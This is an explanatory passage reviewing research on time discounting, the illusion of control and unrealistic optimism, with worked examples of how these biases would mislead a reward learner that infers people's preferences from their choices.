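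Part of the explanation may lie in $v$ instead. In 1996 Chapman measured how much her subjects valued different sums and used the result to convert their choices from dollars into utility. Measured in utility, their discount rates were substantially lower and the magnitude effect was much smaller. So a learner with a constant discount factor, which would fit such answers by changing the shape of the reward function, is sometimes partly right. To find out how much of that change is justified, it needs evidence about the value of money that doesn't involve waiting.

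### Rates from −6% to infinity

By 2002 psychologists and economists had published at least 42 sets of estimates of the discount rate. Frederick and colleagues compared them and found yearly rates from −6% to infinity. Unlike the range of estimates of the speed of light, this range did not narrow over the years.

Some of the spread comes from converting short delays into yearly rates. A person who wants 5% more money for waiting three days has a compounded yearly rate of about 37,700%, so studies with delays of days or weeks produce enormous figures from ordinary answers. The studies also measured different things and called them all impatience. They covered money, rice, corn, heroin, health and years of life, and some inferred the rate from the extra price people paid for efficient household appliances.

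People's answers to even a simple question about money can reflect more than impatience. Benzion, Rapoport and Yagil asked people to imagine arriving to collect their earnings from a "financially solid" public institute that was temporarily short of funds, and to name a later sum that would be as good as being paid now. Like Thaler's subjects, these people may have doubted that the later payment would come. They had also lived through three-digit inflation, which is another reason to want more later. Others might consider what they could earn by investing the money, or expect to be richer in four years and need it less. All of these considerations raise the measured discount rate, even for someone who cares about the future as much as the present.

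Uncertainty alone can greatly reduce people's preference for immediate money. Keren and Roelofsma offered one group 100 florins now or 110 in a month, and 82% chose the 100. Another group chose between the same sums, each with a 50% chance of being paid, and only 39% preferred the earlier one. This drop is what we would expect if immediate money attracts people largely because it is certain.

The evidence that discount rates fall with delay was also weaker than it looked. Across all the studies, longer delays went with lower rates, but when Frederick and colleagues excluded studies with average delays of a year or less, the correlation between delay and discount factor was almost zero (−0.0026). In 2001, Read suggested that people discount more in total when a period is divided into parts. He asked subjects about a 24-month period and the three eight-month periods within it. The rates for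 the three parts were about equal, and together they implied more discounting than the subjects applied to the whole. Under hyperbolic discounting, the first eight months would have the highest rate, and the discounting over the three parts would multiply to that over the whole.

### A formula for theorists

Economists began losing interest in measuring a universal curve well before 2002. Grüne-Yanoff argues that the divergent results forced them to give up the idea of a directly measurable discount rate. They kept the discount function as an assumption for explaining other behaviour, such as overspending and self-imposed commitments, for which an approximate shape was enough.

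David Laibson supplied one in 1997, when he took up Phelps and Pollak's quasi-hyperbolic formula, which the philosopher Jon Elster had first applied to individuals in 1979. In Laibson's notation, rewards now and after one, two and three periods have the weights

$$1,\quad \beta\delta,\quad \beta\delta^2,\quad \beta\delta^3, \dots$$

where $\delta$ is an ordinary discount factor and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, scales down everything that isn't immediate. (This $\beta$ has no connection with the rationality parameter in the Boltzmann formula.) A person with a $\beta$ below 1 has present bias, which means giving the immediate present extra weight over all later times. Laibson wrote that the function "mimics the qualitative property of the hyperbolic discounting function" while remaining almost as tractable as the exponential.

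The two shapes predict different behaviour. In a choice between \$100 and \$110 a day later, with $\beta = 0.8$ and $\delta = 1$, the \$110 is worth \$88 on the day of the first payment, as it was under Mazur's formula with $k = 0.25$ per day. But a person with Mazur's discount function gives up the plan to wait for the \$110 about six days before the \$100 is available, whereas a quasi-hyperbolic person keeps to it until the day the \$100 is available.

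The quasi-hyperbolic formula is easy to work with because discounting between future dates is exponential. A theorist can use $\delta$ to calculate one value for each future state, which a true hyperbola doesn't allow, and apply $\beta$ only to the current choice. Economists also already knew how to solve the game the formula creates between a person's present and future selves. Laibson used the formula to show why someone might put money into a house, where it is hard to reach. He and his collaborators later showed that simulated households with present bias, like real households, hold a good deal of wealth before retirement, keep little of it in cash, and run up large credit-card debts.

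Psychologists meanwhile studied the strategies people use to control themselves, and psychology and economics drifted apart. Among 172 grants that the US National Science Foundation had made since 1988 for work on discounting or self-control, Grüne-Yanoff found none shared by a psychologist and an economist. He still counts the exchange as a success, because economics gained new experimental methods and a new discount function, and psychology gained a way of drawing its data as a curve. But he considers the quasi-hyperbolic formula unsuitable for measurement, because it preserves only the general shape of the hyperbola. Experimenters have estimated $\beta$ anyway. The formula's main advantage was convenience, which matters to anyone who uses it for reward inference.

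### Three people with the same tastes

Anyone whose plans change must have some expectation about their own future choices. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) shows how much this expectation matters. Suppose you have to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that evening's film. The cinema is showing a mediocre film on the first Saturday, then a good one, a great one and one with Johnny Depp. Missing them means a loss of 3, 5, 8 and 13, respectively. The benefit of the report comes later and is the same whichever Saturday you choose, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Let $\delta$ be 1 and $\beta$ be 1/2, so that a future loss counts half as much as an immediate one.

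A time-consistent person, with $\beta = 1$, writes the report in week 1 at a cost of 3.

A naive person has $\beta = 1/2$ but expects to behave consistently from next week on. In week 1, writing the report costs 3 now but seems to cost only 2.5 (half of 5) next week, so the person goes to the cinema. In week 2, the person compares 5 now with 4 (half of 8) next week and puts the report off again. The same happens in week 3, when the person compares 8 now with 6.5 (half of 13) next week. The person then has to write the report in week 4, at a cost of 13.

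A sophisticated person has the same $\beta$ and works backwards.

1. In week 3, the person would compare 8 with 6.5 and put the report off.
2. In week 2, waiting would therefore mean writing in week 4, which counts as 6.5. Writing now costs 5, so the person would write.
3. In week 1, waiting means writing in week 2, which counts as 2.5. That is less than 3, so the person sees the mediocre film and writes the report the following Saturday.

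A learner that assumes optimal planning will get the naive person's preferences wrong. An optimal planner who acts in week 4 gives up no more by acting then than in any other week, so the learner concludes that the Depp film is the one this person least minds missing, when it is the one they most want to see. An assistant that relied on this estimate would schedule future reports for the evenings with the best films.

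Assuming Boltzmann rationality doesn't prevent the mistake. Suppose a learner with a rationality parameter of 1 compares the true costs with the same costs in reverse order, and assumes that a person who waits expects to write the report in the cheapest remaining week. Under the true costs, the chances of waiting in weeks 1, 2 and 3 are about 12%, 5% and 0.7%, so the chance of waiting all three times is about 0.004%. Under the reversed costs, the chance of waiting all three times is 87%. A single late report therefore favours the reversed costs by about 23,000 to 1.

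Foresight helped the sophisticated person here, but it can also do harm. O'Donoghue and Rabin change the example so that you have a coupon for only one of the four films and no report to write. The pleasure is now immediate, so present bias makes people go too early. The naive person waits until week 3, still expecting to see the Depp film, and then gives in. The sophisticated person foresees giving in during week 3, and so would go in week 2, because the good film is worth 5 and waiting is worth only half of 8. In week 1 the choice is therefore between 3 now and half of 5 later, and the person uses the coupon on the mediocre film.

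| Person | Writes the report in | Uses the coupon in |
|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent | Week 1, missing the mediocre film | Week 4, for the Depp film |
| Naive | Week 4, missing the Depp film | Week 3, for the great film |
| Sophisticated | Week 2, missing the good film | Week 1, for the mediocre film |

All three people rank the films identically, and the last two also have the same discount function. A learner therefore has to model what people believe about their future selves as well as how they discount. People's plans would be useful evidence. If asked in week 1, both the naive and the sophisticated person would promise the report for week 2, but only the sophisticated one would deliver it then.

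Real people seem to fall between the extremes. Ariely and Wertenbroch let executive students at MIT set their own deadlines for three papers, with a penalty of 1% for each day late. A fully naive student would see no reason to set an early deadline, yet many did. But few spaced their deadlines evenly, and the rest got worse results than students with evenly spaced deadlines. In later work O'Donoghue and Rabin modelled people who foresee their present bias but underestimate it, and showed that even slight naivety can lead to severe procrastination. Someone might never spend half an hour tidying the garage shelves because they always intend to spend a whole day on the garage soon.

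### Rubinstein's objection

Drawing on three experiments of his own, Rubinstein (2003) objected in *Economics and Psychology* that economists had rejected exponential discounting because of a few experiments and adopted a replacement that similar experiments could reject just as easily.

In one experiment, students at Tel Aviv and Princeton each answered one of two questions about imaginary money. Offered \$467.00 in June 2004 or \$607.07 a year later, 55% chose to wait. Offered \$467.00 on 16 June 2005 or \$467.39 the next day, 54% chose not to wait. Hyperbolic discounting makes people more impatient about earlier days than about later ones, so someone who refuses 39 cents for a day's wait in June 2005 should also refuse it for each of the 365 days before. That adds up to \$142.35, more than the \$140.07 offered for the year, so the same person should also refuse to wait the year. Both majorities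 were narrow and no student answered both questions, so the experiment shows only that some of them must have had preferences that contradict the theory.

Another experiment provides better evidence because the same 81 students answered both questions, two weeks apart. In one, they chose between four payments of \$1,000 and four payments of \$997, each a month earlier. In the other, they chose between a single \$1,000 in December and \$997 in November. Under hyperbolic discounting, anyone who gives up \$3 to get the last payment a month earlier should do the same for the earlier payments, and so choose the earlier series. Yet 19 of the 81 took the earlier single payment and the later series, while only 6 did the opposite. In the remaining experiment, 43% of students refused to wait an extra day for a new stereo due in two months for \$2 off. Only 31% refused to wait 60 days, starting tomorrow,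 for \$120 off, which is also \$2 a day.

Rubinstein's alternative is a three-step procedure. A person first checks whether one option is both larger and sooner. If neither is, the person checks whether the options are similar in amount or in date, and if they are similar in only one, chooses based on the other. Otherwise, the person uses some further criterion. In the first experiment, \$467.00 and \$467.39 look alike, so the person chooses the earlier payment. The same procedure explains the classic evidence for hyperbolic discounting, because today and a year from now seem very different, while ten and eleven years from now seem much the same.

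Rubinstein's procedure is plausible but loose. He doesn't specify the further criterion or say in advance which amounts will count as similar, so the procedure can fit many results after the fact. For a reward learner, the important possibility is that none of the participants in these experiments used a discount function. A curve fitted to their answers would then partly reflect which numbers the experimenter chose.

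### Money, work and difficult questions

Another criticism is that choices about money may not reveal how people discount utility. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Time Preferences*, found 222 publications, more than 60% of which relied on choices between an earlier and a later payment. Such choices measure the discounting of utility only if people spend each payment on the day they receive it, and most people don't, because they have savings or can borrow. In principle, someone who can save or borrow at the market interest rate should choose whichever payment is worth more at that rate, however impatient they are about consumption. Cohen and colleagues also report that in almost all cases the measured time preferences explain less than 5% of the differences between people in economic behaviour that involves the future. They expect better methods to improve this only modestly,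 since many things besides impatience affect such behaviour.

They recommend giving people something they consume at a known time, such as a spoonful of ice cream now or two on a later date. Unpleasant work is also suitable, because people can't store it as they can money. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) had students divide tedious tasks between two dates, then divide them again when the earlier date arrived, which directly tests whether they changed their minds. The students put off more work than they had planned, and the estimate of $\beta$ was about 0.9. In a companion experiment with money, it was about 0.97, close to no present bias. Students with more present bias about work were more likely to accept a binding commitment to their earlier plan.

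A meta-analysis by Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021) broadly supports this difference. They collected 220 estimates of $\beta$ from 28 articles that used the same kind of allocation task. People were present-biased on average, but the estimates varied a great deal, mainly depending on whether the reward was money. There were also signs that researchers had selectively reported results showing present bias, and correcting for this weakened the difference between money and other rewards.

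Ruggeri and colleagues (2022) asked 13,629 people in 61 countries questions about hypothetical money, with amounts adapted to local currencies and incomes. The familiar anomalies appeared consistently, so they are not peculiar to American students. Poorer people did not show a significantly different pattern of choices, though a country's economic inequality and broader financial conditions were related to how its people chose. Because the questions were about money, however, we can't tell from them whether the anomalies come from impatience.

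Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023) suggest that much of the hyperbolic pattern comes from the difficulty of the questions. They gave people problems that required the same calculations as a choice about delayed payments but involved no delay, and found almost the same pattern. It was stronger in people who chose inconsistently or said they were unsure of their answers, and it grew when the experimenters made the problems harder. Someone who finds it hard to work out what 48 months of discounting does to \$100 may give an answer too close to the one for 12 months. The discount rate will then seem to fall with delay even if the person actually discounts exponentially. This explanation applies less easily to the students who put off their work, because they revised a plan when its date arrived.

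### Discount functions for a reward learner

It is safer to give a learner a family of discount functions and have it estimate the parameters for each person, because none of this evidence supports a universal discount rate or even a universal curve. Loewenstein and Prelec's function includes the exponential and Mazur's hyperbola as special cases, and the quasi-hyperbolic weights capture the sharp difference between now and later. The learner also needs to allow for both naive and sophisticated planning, since O'Donoghue and Rabin's example shows that the same discount function can lead to different actions. Researchers have since built reward learners that make some of these allowances. Data from other people can supply the prior probabilities, as long as these priors are spread widely enough for a person's own behaviour to outweigh them.

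The learner should also let the parameters differ between kinds of outcome. A student who chooses \$110 next month over \$100 today may still put off writing a paper every evening, so the choices about money would be poor predictors of the writing. For money, the learner should first estimate how much the person values different amounts from choices that involve no delay, as Chapman did, and then attribute the remaining pattern to impatience.

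An assistant can also use choices without delay to check whether a person is struggling with the calculation. If their answers have the same hyperbolic shape when no waiting is involved, the assistant should work out the totals and ask again before concluding that they care little about next year.

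## Illusions of control, from 1975 to now

Impatience affects how much people value an outcome at a given date, whereas the illusion of control affects what they think their actions will do. Two people who want the same things may behave differently because only one of them believes that choosing a lottery ticket makes it more likely to win. The psychologist Ellen Langer named the effect in *The Illusion of Control* (1975), defining it as an expectation of personal success "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant". She suspected that people carry over habits from tasks that need skill, where choosing carefully, knowing the task, getting involved and facing a weak opponent do help. Her experiments added these features to games of chance. In one, people cut cards against a competitor who seemed either confident or nervous, although nerves make no difference to which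 card comes up.

### The lottery tickets

In Langer's best-known experiment, office workers bought \$1 tickets for a real lottery. The tickets were cards with pictures of football players. According to Clark and Wohl (2021), 27 workers chose a card from an array, and 26 took the one the experimenter handed them. The experimenter matched each card in the second group to one chosen in the first, so that neither group had the more popular players.

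A few days later, shortly before the draw, the experimenter found a pretext to ask the workers how much they would sell their tickets for. *Why Are People Reluctant to Exchange Lottery Tickets?* (Bar-Hillel and Neter, 1996) reports that those who had chosen their tickets asked for over \$8 on average, and the others asked for \$2. Ten of the choosers and five of the others at first refused to sell. With 53 tickets and a prize of \$53, a ticket was worth \$1 on average. A price of \$8 would make sense for someone who thought they had a 15% chance of winning, but the actual chance was just under 2%.

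But the prices are only indirect evidence of what the workers believed. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, point out that the choosers may have liked the player they picked, or expected to regret selling a winning ticket more if they had picked it themselves. Bar-Hillel and Neter had already shown that people often refuse to swap lottery tickets even when they don't think their own is more likely to win. They gave tickets to 61 engineering students and offered an expensive truffle to anyone willing to swap. Thirty-six refused, yet only 5 of the 36 thought their own ticket more likely to win than the others, and 4 thought it less likely. When students were asked to swap pens instead, over 90% agreed, presumably because nobody expects to regret giving up a pen for an identical one. The experiment shows that a high asking price is a poor measure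 of how likely people think their ticket is to win, but it doesn't exclude a further effect of choice, because the students had not chosen their tickets.

*The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) quotes a 1995 article by Kühberger, Perner and colleagues, who tried to reproduce Langer's result and a related finding in four experiments and failed. They also found no earlier replication of the lottery study in the social psychology and decision theory literature.

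### The button and the light

In 1979 Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson let students press a button or leave it alone, showed them whether a light came on, and then asked them directly how much control their presses had given them over the light. The correct answer is the difference between how often the light comes on after a press and how often it comes on without one. If it comes on 75% of the time either way, the student has no control.

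As The Medical Republic's *Sorry, depression doesn’t mean you’re more realistic* recounts, students who weren't depressed overestimated their control over a light, while depressed students judged theirs more accurately. The overestimates were largest when the light came on often. Cobbs later ran similar tasks and found that people based their estimates on how often they succeeded and paid little attention to their actual control. Part of the problem may be that people who want the light on keep pressing the button. If the light comes on 75% of the time regardless, someone who presses on 36 of 40 trials will see it come on after about 27 presses and have only four trials to learn what happens without pressing.

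The finding about depression became known as "depressive realism", the idea that depressed people are sadder but wiser. It has not held up well. Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, repeated one of the original experiments with newer methods and found no association between symptoms of depression and accuracy. A critic quoted in Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?* replied that they had repeated only the second of four experiments, which had the least robust findings, and that depressive realism appears only under certain conditions. But studies of patients also count against the idea. Cobbs found clinically depressed people no more accurate than others. *Depressive realism and clinical depression* found that their judgments were consistently more negative, which made them look accurate when they had no control, because the most negative answer was then correct. There is therefore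 no good reason for a reward learner to treat a depressed demonstrator's beliefs as more accurate than anyone else's.

### Thompson's account

In 1998 Suzanne Thompson and colleagues argued that Langer's explanation, that people confuse skill with chance, could not account for all the variation in the effect. They proposed that people use a rule of thumb, the control heuristic, and judge that they control an outcome when they intended it and see a connection between it and their own action. Someone who throws a die hoping for a six, and gets one, meets both conditions by chance, because they wanted the six and it came straight after the throw. The rule usually works because real control tends to meet both conditions too. But it can also make people underestimate their control. Someone whose efforts produce results only months later may see no connection and deny an influence they have.

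The heuristic helps explain why many conditions strengthen the illusion. Frequent success makes act and outcome seem connected more often, and a strong need for the outcome makes the intention more prominent. Practice at the task, physical involvement and competition also increase the illusion, while feedback that stresses failure can weaken or even reverse it. *Beyond mediation* (2025) reports an online experiment in which 150 psychology students' expectations of a treatment influenced their later judgements of its effect. This influence was partly direct and partly through behaviour, because expectations affected how the students used the treatment and therefore what evidence they saw.

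Langer and Roth reported in 1975 that people who guessed coin tosses thought they were better at it if their wins came early. Eben, Chen and colleagues repeated the study online in 2022, in *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*, and found the same effect, though smaller than they had expected. Whether this is an illusion of control is debatable, because people can think they are good at predicting a coin toss without believing that they influence it. *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency* criticises studies of this kind for treating perceived control as one thing that a single question can measure.

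Money can reduce the illusion. In an experiment by Dunn and Wilson, it was more evident when people could win or lose 50 cents than when they could win or lose \$5. Tang, in *Depressed and Nondepressed Students*, paid people for accurate judgements, and those who weren't depressed became more accurate at once but went back to overestimating on later tasks. A learner that has observed someone only in small, casual decisions may therefore overestimate the illusion in important ones.

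Presson and Benassi published a meta-analysis of this research in 1996. A later one, *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control*, reports an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.75). If judgements follow a bell curve, about 73% of people exposed to a condition that induces the illusion report more control than the average person who is not exposed to one. The figure averages over different conditions and measures of the illusion, so a learner can't infer from it how wrong a particular person's probabilities are in a particular task.

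### Errors in both directions

Most of these experiments gave people no control at all, so any error in estimating their control had to be an overestimate, which counts as an illusion of control. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, also tested people who had a great deal of control and found that they underestimated it.

*The illusion of the illusion of control* (Collins, 2016) describes a task in which Gino and colleagues had people click a mouse to change the colour of a screen. When clicking worked 0% or 15% of the time, people thought they had more control than they did. When it worked 85% of the time, they thought they had less, and at 100% they were accurate. Gino and colleagues concluded that people simply make imperfect estimates of their control. For example, suppose someone unsure of their impressions moves every estimate a fifth of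 the way towards 50%. They would put their control at 10% when it is 0%, at 22% when it is 15%, and at 78% when it is 85%. The accurate answers at 100% don't fit this rule, perhaps because people have little reason to doubt their control when every click works.

There is reason to be cautious about the data. Moore says on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report the source of the data in their joint papers, that Gino handled all the data files for this one. Other researchers have accused her of fabricating data in other work, which she denies. Moore adds that he and colleagues have since repeated the second of the three studies and largely reproduced its results. People in Cobbs's experiments also overestimated low control and underestimated high control, which provides independent support.

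If people's estimates of their influence drift towards the middle, the learner's correction has to depend on how much control the person really has. The learner should assume that people overestimate their influence when they have little control and underestimate it when their actions are effective. It could correct every demonstrator in the same direction if people always overestimated their influence.

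### Whether choosing causes the illusion

Klusowski and colleagues examined choice, the feature that Langer's lottery made famous, in 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 people. In one experiment, people received 50 cents and could bet any part of it on a number from 1 to 6, which paid six times the bet if it came up. Half chose their own number, and the computer assigned numbers to the rest. Both groups bet 21 cents on average. Seven lottery experiments, including some with a roulette wheel or unknown odds, produced no significant difference between the groups. The measures were sensitive enough to detect real control. When the numbers had different chances of winning, so that choosing helped, choosers bet 25 cents and the others 20.

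A difference did appear when the experimenters asked people to state their chances as percentages. With three identical boxes, one of which contained \$1, people who chose a box gave it a 35.6% chance on average, while people who were assigned one gave it 32.1%. But choosing may not have changed anyone's beliefs. Suppose a fifth of people think from the start that the middle box has a 60% chance and the other two have 20% each. If they can choose, they take the middle box and report 60%. If the computer assigns the boxes at random, their reports average 33.3%. If everyone else reports 33.3% in both cases, the overall average is 38.7% among people who choose and 33.3% among people who don't.

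To find out which explanation was right, Klusowski and colleagues asked some people for their estimates before anyone had a box. In one experiment, 33% of them already gave the boxes unequal chances, although the instructions said the chances were equal. The average estimate for the box each person thought most likely was 39.9% before a choice, 38.4% after one, and 39.7% after the computer had assigned a box. In a second experiment, estimates also didn't increase after people chose.

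These results make it unlikely that choice alone produces much of an illusion of control, at least in simple online lotteries with small prizes. They don't contradict the meta-analysis, which covers several other possible causes. Klusowski and colleagues say that competition, familiarity or active involvement might still create a real illusion.

For a learner, it matters whether the false belief comes before the choice. Someone who has always thought the middle box was lucky will be just as happy if an assistant picks it for them, whereas someone who thinks that picking a box themselves makes it lucky will insist on doing so. Both overestimate their chance of winning, but only the second has an illusion of control.

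### What a demonstrator would do

A demonstrator with this illusion should take more risks when acting personally. Suppose a bet on dice costs \$10 and pays \$25 with a chance of one in three, for an average return of \$8.33. A person who believes the chance is one in two when they throw the dice themselves expects \$12.50 and accepts. When a croupier throws, the same person judges the odds correctly and declines. A learner that saw only the accepted bets would infer a taste for risk. If it also saw the declined bets but still assumed the person's beliefs were accurate, it would have to conclude that throwing the dice is itself worth at least \$1.67 to them, and an assistant acting on that conclusion would look for more dice games. Some people do enjoy throwing dice, so part of the inferred preference could be real.

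The illusion also makes people repeat useless actions. Johar describes a basketball fan who drinks a certain brand of soda while her team wins, and keeps buying it for later games to help the team. In five experiments, people preferred such "lucky" products more strongly if they had a high desire for control but felt little able to exert it. Say the soda costs \$2, a win is worth \$30 to the fan, and she believes that the soda raises her team's chances by ten percentage points. She expects a benefit of \$3, so she buys it. The learner's model correctly assumes that the soda has no effect on the game, so the learner infers that she likes the soda enough to pay \$2 for it, and each further purchase strengthens that inference. Her assistant might then stock the fridge with a drink she doesn't care for. A fan who was merely optimistic about the team would expect a win with or without the soda,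 so she would have no reason to buy it.

People who overrate their own influence should also be reluctant to delegate. Suppose an investor could put \$10,000 in a fund that earns 6% a year, but picks shares herself, expecting 8%, and earns 4%. A learner that assumes her beliefs are accurate infers that she enjoys picking shares enough to give up \$200 a year for it. An assistant that relies on this inference leaves the portfolio alone and may give her other financial decisions to make. The experimental evidence for this reluctance to delegate is weaker than for the other behaviours. In one of the experiments by Klusowski and colleagues, people could either choose one of four identical-looking chocolates or have one selected at random, and 69% preferred the random selection. A chocolate matters far less than a portfolio, but the result is a reason not to assume that everyone wants to make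 their own decisions.

Underestimating control leads to the opposite mistake. Suppose daily exercises would raise a patient's chance of recovery from 20% to 80%, but the patient thinks they would raise it only from 40% to 60%. Recovery is worth 10 to the patient, and the effort of exercising subtracts 3. The patient expects a benefit of 2 and skips the exercises, although the true benefit is 6. A learner that assumes the patient's beliefs are accurate concludes that recovery is worth less than 5 to the patient, because at any higher value the exercises would be worth the effort. An assistant that accepted this estimate might stop reminding the patient to exercise, when it would do better to explain how well the exercises work.

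A learner can detect these errors most directly by varying who acts. If the gambler declines the same bet when someone else throws the dice, the learner can ask the gambler to estimate the chance of winning in each case. It can also tell the fan that the soda has no effect, or show the investor her past returns next to the fund's. A person who then behaves differently was probably acting on a false belief, while someone who believes the information and continues probably values the activity itself.

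## Unrealistic optimism, from 1980 to now

A gambler under the illusion of control expects to win when throwing the dice personally, while an optimistic gambler expects to win whoever throws them. Psychologists use the word "optimism" for several easily confused findings: people rate their own prospects above other people's, expect better results than they get, and revise their expectations more after good news than after bad. The gap between expected and actual results matters most for reward learning, because people plan using estimates of what will happen to them rather than comparisons with other people. The early research, however, mostly compared people with their peers.

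### Better than the average student

Weinstein (1980), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, asked 258 college students how much their own chances of experiencing 42 events differed from their classmates' chances. On the whole, they rated their chances as above average for good events and below average for bad ones. Any one student could be right, but the students' chances can't, on average, be better than the class average. Later researchers have mostly used a scale from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely). They take a group average below zero for a bad event as evidence of optimism.

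Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, an article that borrows Weinstein's title, showed that people with no bias can produce the same result. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, illustrate the argument with lung cancer, which about 6% of people in the UK get. Suppose that everyone knows their own future. The 6% who will get the disease circle +3, the highest answer available. The other 94% know they are safe and modestly circle −1. The average is

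$$0.06 \times 3 + 0.94 \times (-1) = -0.76$$

so a researcher would call the group optimistic, although nobody in it has made a mistake. To bring the average to zero, the future patients would have to circle a number close to 16. Small samples add to the problem. A random sample of 100 people contains fewer than six future patients 44% of the time and more than six only 39% of the time, so more studies err towards apparent optimism than away from it.

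People who don't know their future can produce the pattern too. Guesses about rare risks tend to be too high, because a scale that starts at zero leaves more room for error above the true figure than below it. Suppose people put the average risk of this cancer at 20%, and each has some evidence about themselves, such as a family history, that points the right way 80% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, those with worrying evidence should put their own risk at 50%, and those with reassuring evidence at about 6%. Because the disease is rare, 76% of people have reassuring evidence, and the average estimate of one's own risk is 16%. That is below the 20% they assign to the average person, but almost three times the true risk. A learner that mistook their answers for optimism would adjust their risk estimates upward, when they are already too high.

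The statistical explanation can be tested on good events. Most people will not experience a rare good event, so the same arithmetic should make them look pessimistic about it, whereas real optimists would expect it. The table in the *Correction* (2017) to the article by Harris and colleagues gives an average of +1.28 for owning a home, which participants thought happens to 72% of people, and −0.45 for living past 90, which they thought happens to 23%. The results match the prediction only roughly. Participants thought visiting the Amazonian rainforest was even rarer, but its average of −0.12 was not significantly different from zero. Harris and colleagues found no remaining optimism across five studies designed to control for the statistical problems. In two of them, people overestimated the chance of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones.

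Some psychologists attribute the same pattern to egocentrism, in which people notice that they are unlikely to get a rare disease but forget that everyone else is too. This would be an error about other people's risk, so it need not affect anyone's plans. Comparative ratings are therefore weak evidence of whether people judge their own chances accurately, and researchers do better to compare what people predict with what then happens.

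### Finishing later than planned

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, compared predicted and actual completion times. In their first study, they asked 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo, all in the final semester of an honours thesis, when they would hand it in. The students also predicted a date assuming everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished even by then. Four had still not finished two semesters later. The paper's other studies covered smaller tasks.

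| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% |
| School assignments | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37% |
| Personal tasks, such as fixing a bicycle | 5.0 | 9.2 | 43% |
| School projects, predicted while thinking aloud | 6.0 | 7.1 | 44% |
| One-hour computer tutorial | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% |

The first four averages leave out work that people had not finished when the researchers last checked, so they understate the error. The students believed their forecasts. For the school assignments in the second row, they were on average 74% sure of finishing in time. Telling half of them that the researchers would check their accuracy made no difference, which counts against the idea that they were trying to impress anyone. The forecasts were also informative, since students who predicted a later date for the thesis tended to finish later.

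Recordings of students thinking aloud suggest where the error comes from. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for the current project, 3% were about problems that might arise, and 7% were about past projects. Yet in a classroom survey, students said they had finished about two thirds of their earlier projects later than expected. They tended to blame temporary circumstances more for their own delays than for a friend's.

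Buehler and colleagues asked some students to recall when they usually finished assignments like the tutorial, which had little effect on their forecasts. Others also had to work out what finishing date this implied for the tutorial and describe how they might come to finish on that date. On average, this second group predicted they would take 7.0 days, and they took 7.0 days. Their individual forecasts were no more accurate, however. The average was right because some students overestimated how long they would take, which offset the errors of those who underestimated it.

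The tutorial results should make us careful about what the planning fallacy is, because we can't tell from a completion date whether a person misjudged the task or their own willingness to begin it. The work took about an hour, so a student who finished a day or more late can hardly have misjudged the amount of work by that much. The student must have put it off, like O'Donoghue and Rabin's naive procrastinator, who expects to do the job next week and then doesn't.

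The realistic forecasts also had no detectable effect on behaviour. Students finished after 6.3 to 7.0 days on average, whichever instructions they received. The deadline did make a difference, as the average was 4.3 days when it was one week away and 9.1 days when it was two. A learner that corrects for an optimistic forecast is designed on the assumption that the person acted on it, but these students seem to have acted on the deadline. Missing their own forecast had no consequences as long as they met the deadline, so forecasts may have more influence when more depends on them.

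Students erred the other way when they predicted how long someone else would take to finish the tutorial. They said 8.5 days on average, while the person had predicted 5.5 and took 6.8. A learner that wants an unbiased estimate could ask both the demonstrator and a friend, then average their answers. Here that gives 7.0 days, but the two errors can't be relied on to cancel this closely elsewhere.

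### Brain activity and changing one's mind

Papers on reward learning often cite *Neural mechanisms mediating optimism bias* (Sharot, Riccardi and colleagues, 2007) to support the claim that people are optimistic. The claims in its abstract that people expect to live longer than average and underestimate their likelihood of divorce are background. The study itself found that the amygdala and the rostral anterior cingulate cortex were more active when people imagined positive future events than when they imagined negative ones. According to NIMH's *Depression's Flip Side Shares Its Circuitry*, activity in the cingulate was especially strong in people who scored high on scales of optimism. These results help show which parts of the brain are involved, but a reward learner can't use them to work out how far a person's probabilities are from the truth.

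Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, studied beliefs more directly. They asked 19 people aged 19 to 27 to estimate their chances of experiencing 80 unfavourable events, such as various diseases, as described in Scientific American's *Neural Responses Reveal Our Optimistic Bent*. After each estimate, participants saw how common the event was among people like them, and in a second session they estimated their chances again. A figure of 25% for an illness, for example, would be good news for someone who had said 40% and bad news for someone who had said 10%. Both estimates would be off by 15 points, so if people treated good and bad news alike, they would move equally far towards 25%. In the experiment, 79% of participants moved further after good news.

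This would explain how people stay optimistic even when accurate statistics are widely available. But it is a claim about how beliefs change, so a person who started with a very pessimistic estimate of a particular risk could learn in this way and still be too pessimistic about it.

### The dispute over updating

In 2016 the psychologist Punit Shah, with Harris, Hahn and others, extended the statistical critique to this task. They argued that some apparently biased updates are rational. A person's estimate of their own risk combines a guess about the average risk with whatever they know about themselves. When the person learns the true average, only the guess should change. Let $p$ be the person's first estimate of their own risk, $g$ their guess about the average and $b$ the true average. Bayes' theorem then gives the new estimate $p'$ as

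$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times L, \qquad L = \frac{p/(1-p)}{g/(1-g)}$$

where $L$ expresses how far the person's own circumstances raise or lower the risk. Take someone who puts their own risk of robbery at 10% and the average at 40%, and who then learns that the average is 30%. Here $L$ is 1/6, and the new estimate should be 6.7%. The original scoring counts this as bad news, because 30% is more than 10%, and records the person as having moved the wrong way. With enough cases like this, rational people would appear to ignore bad news.

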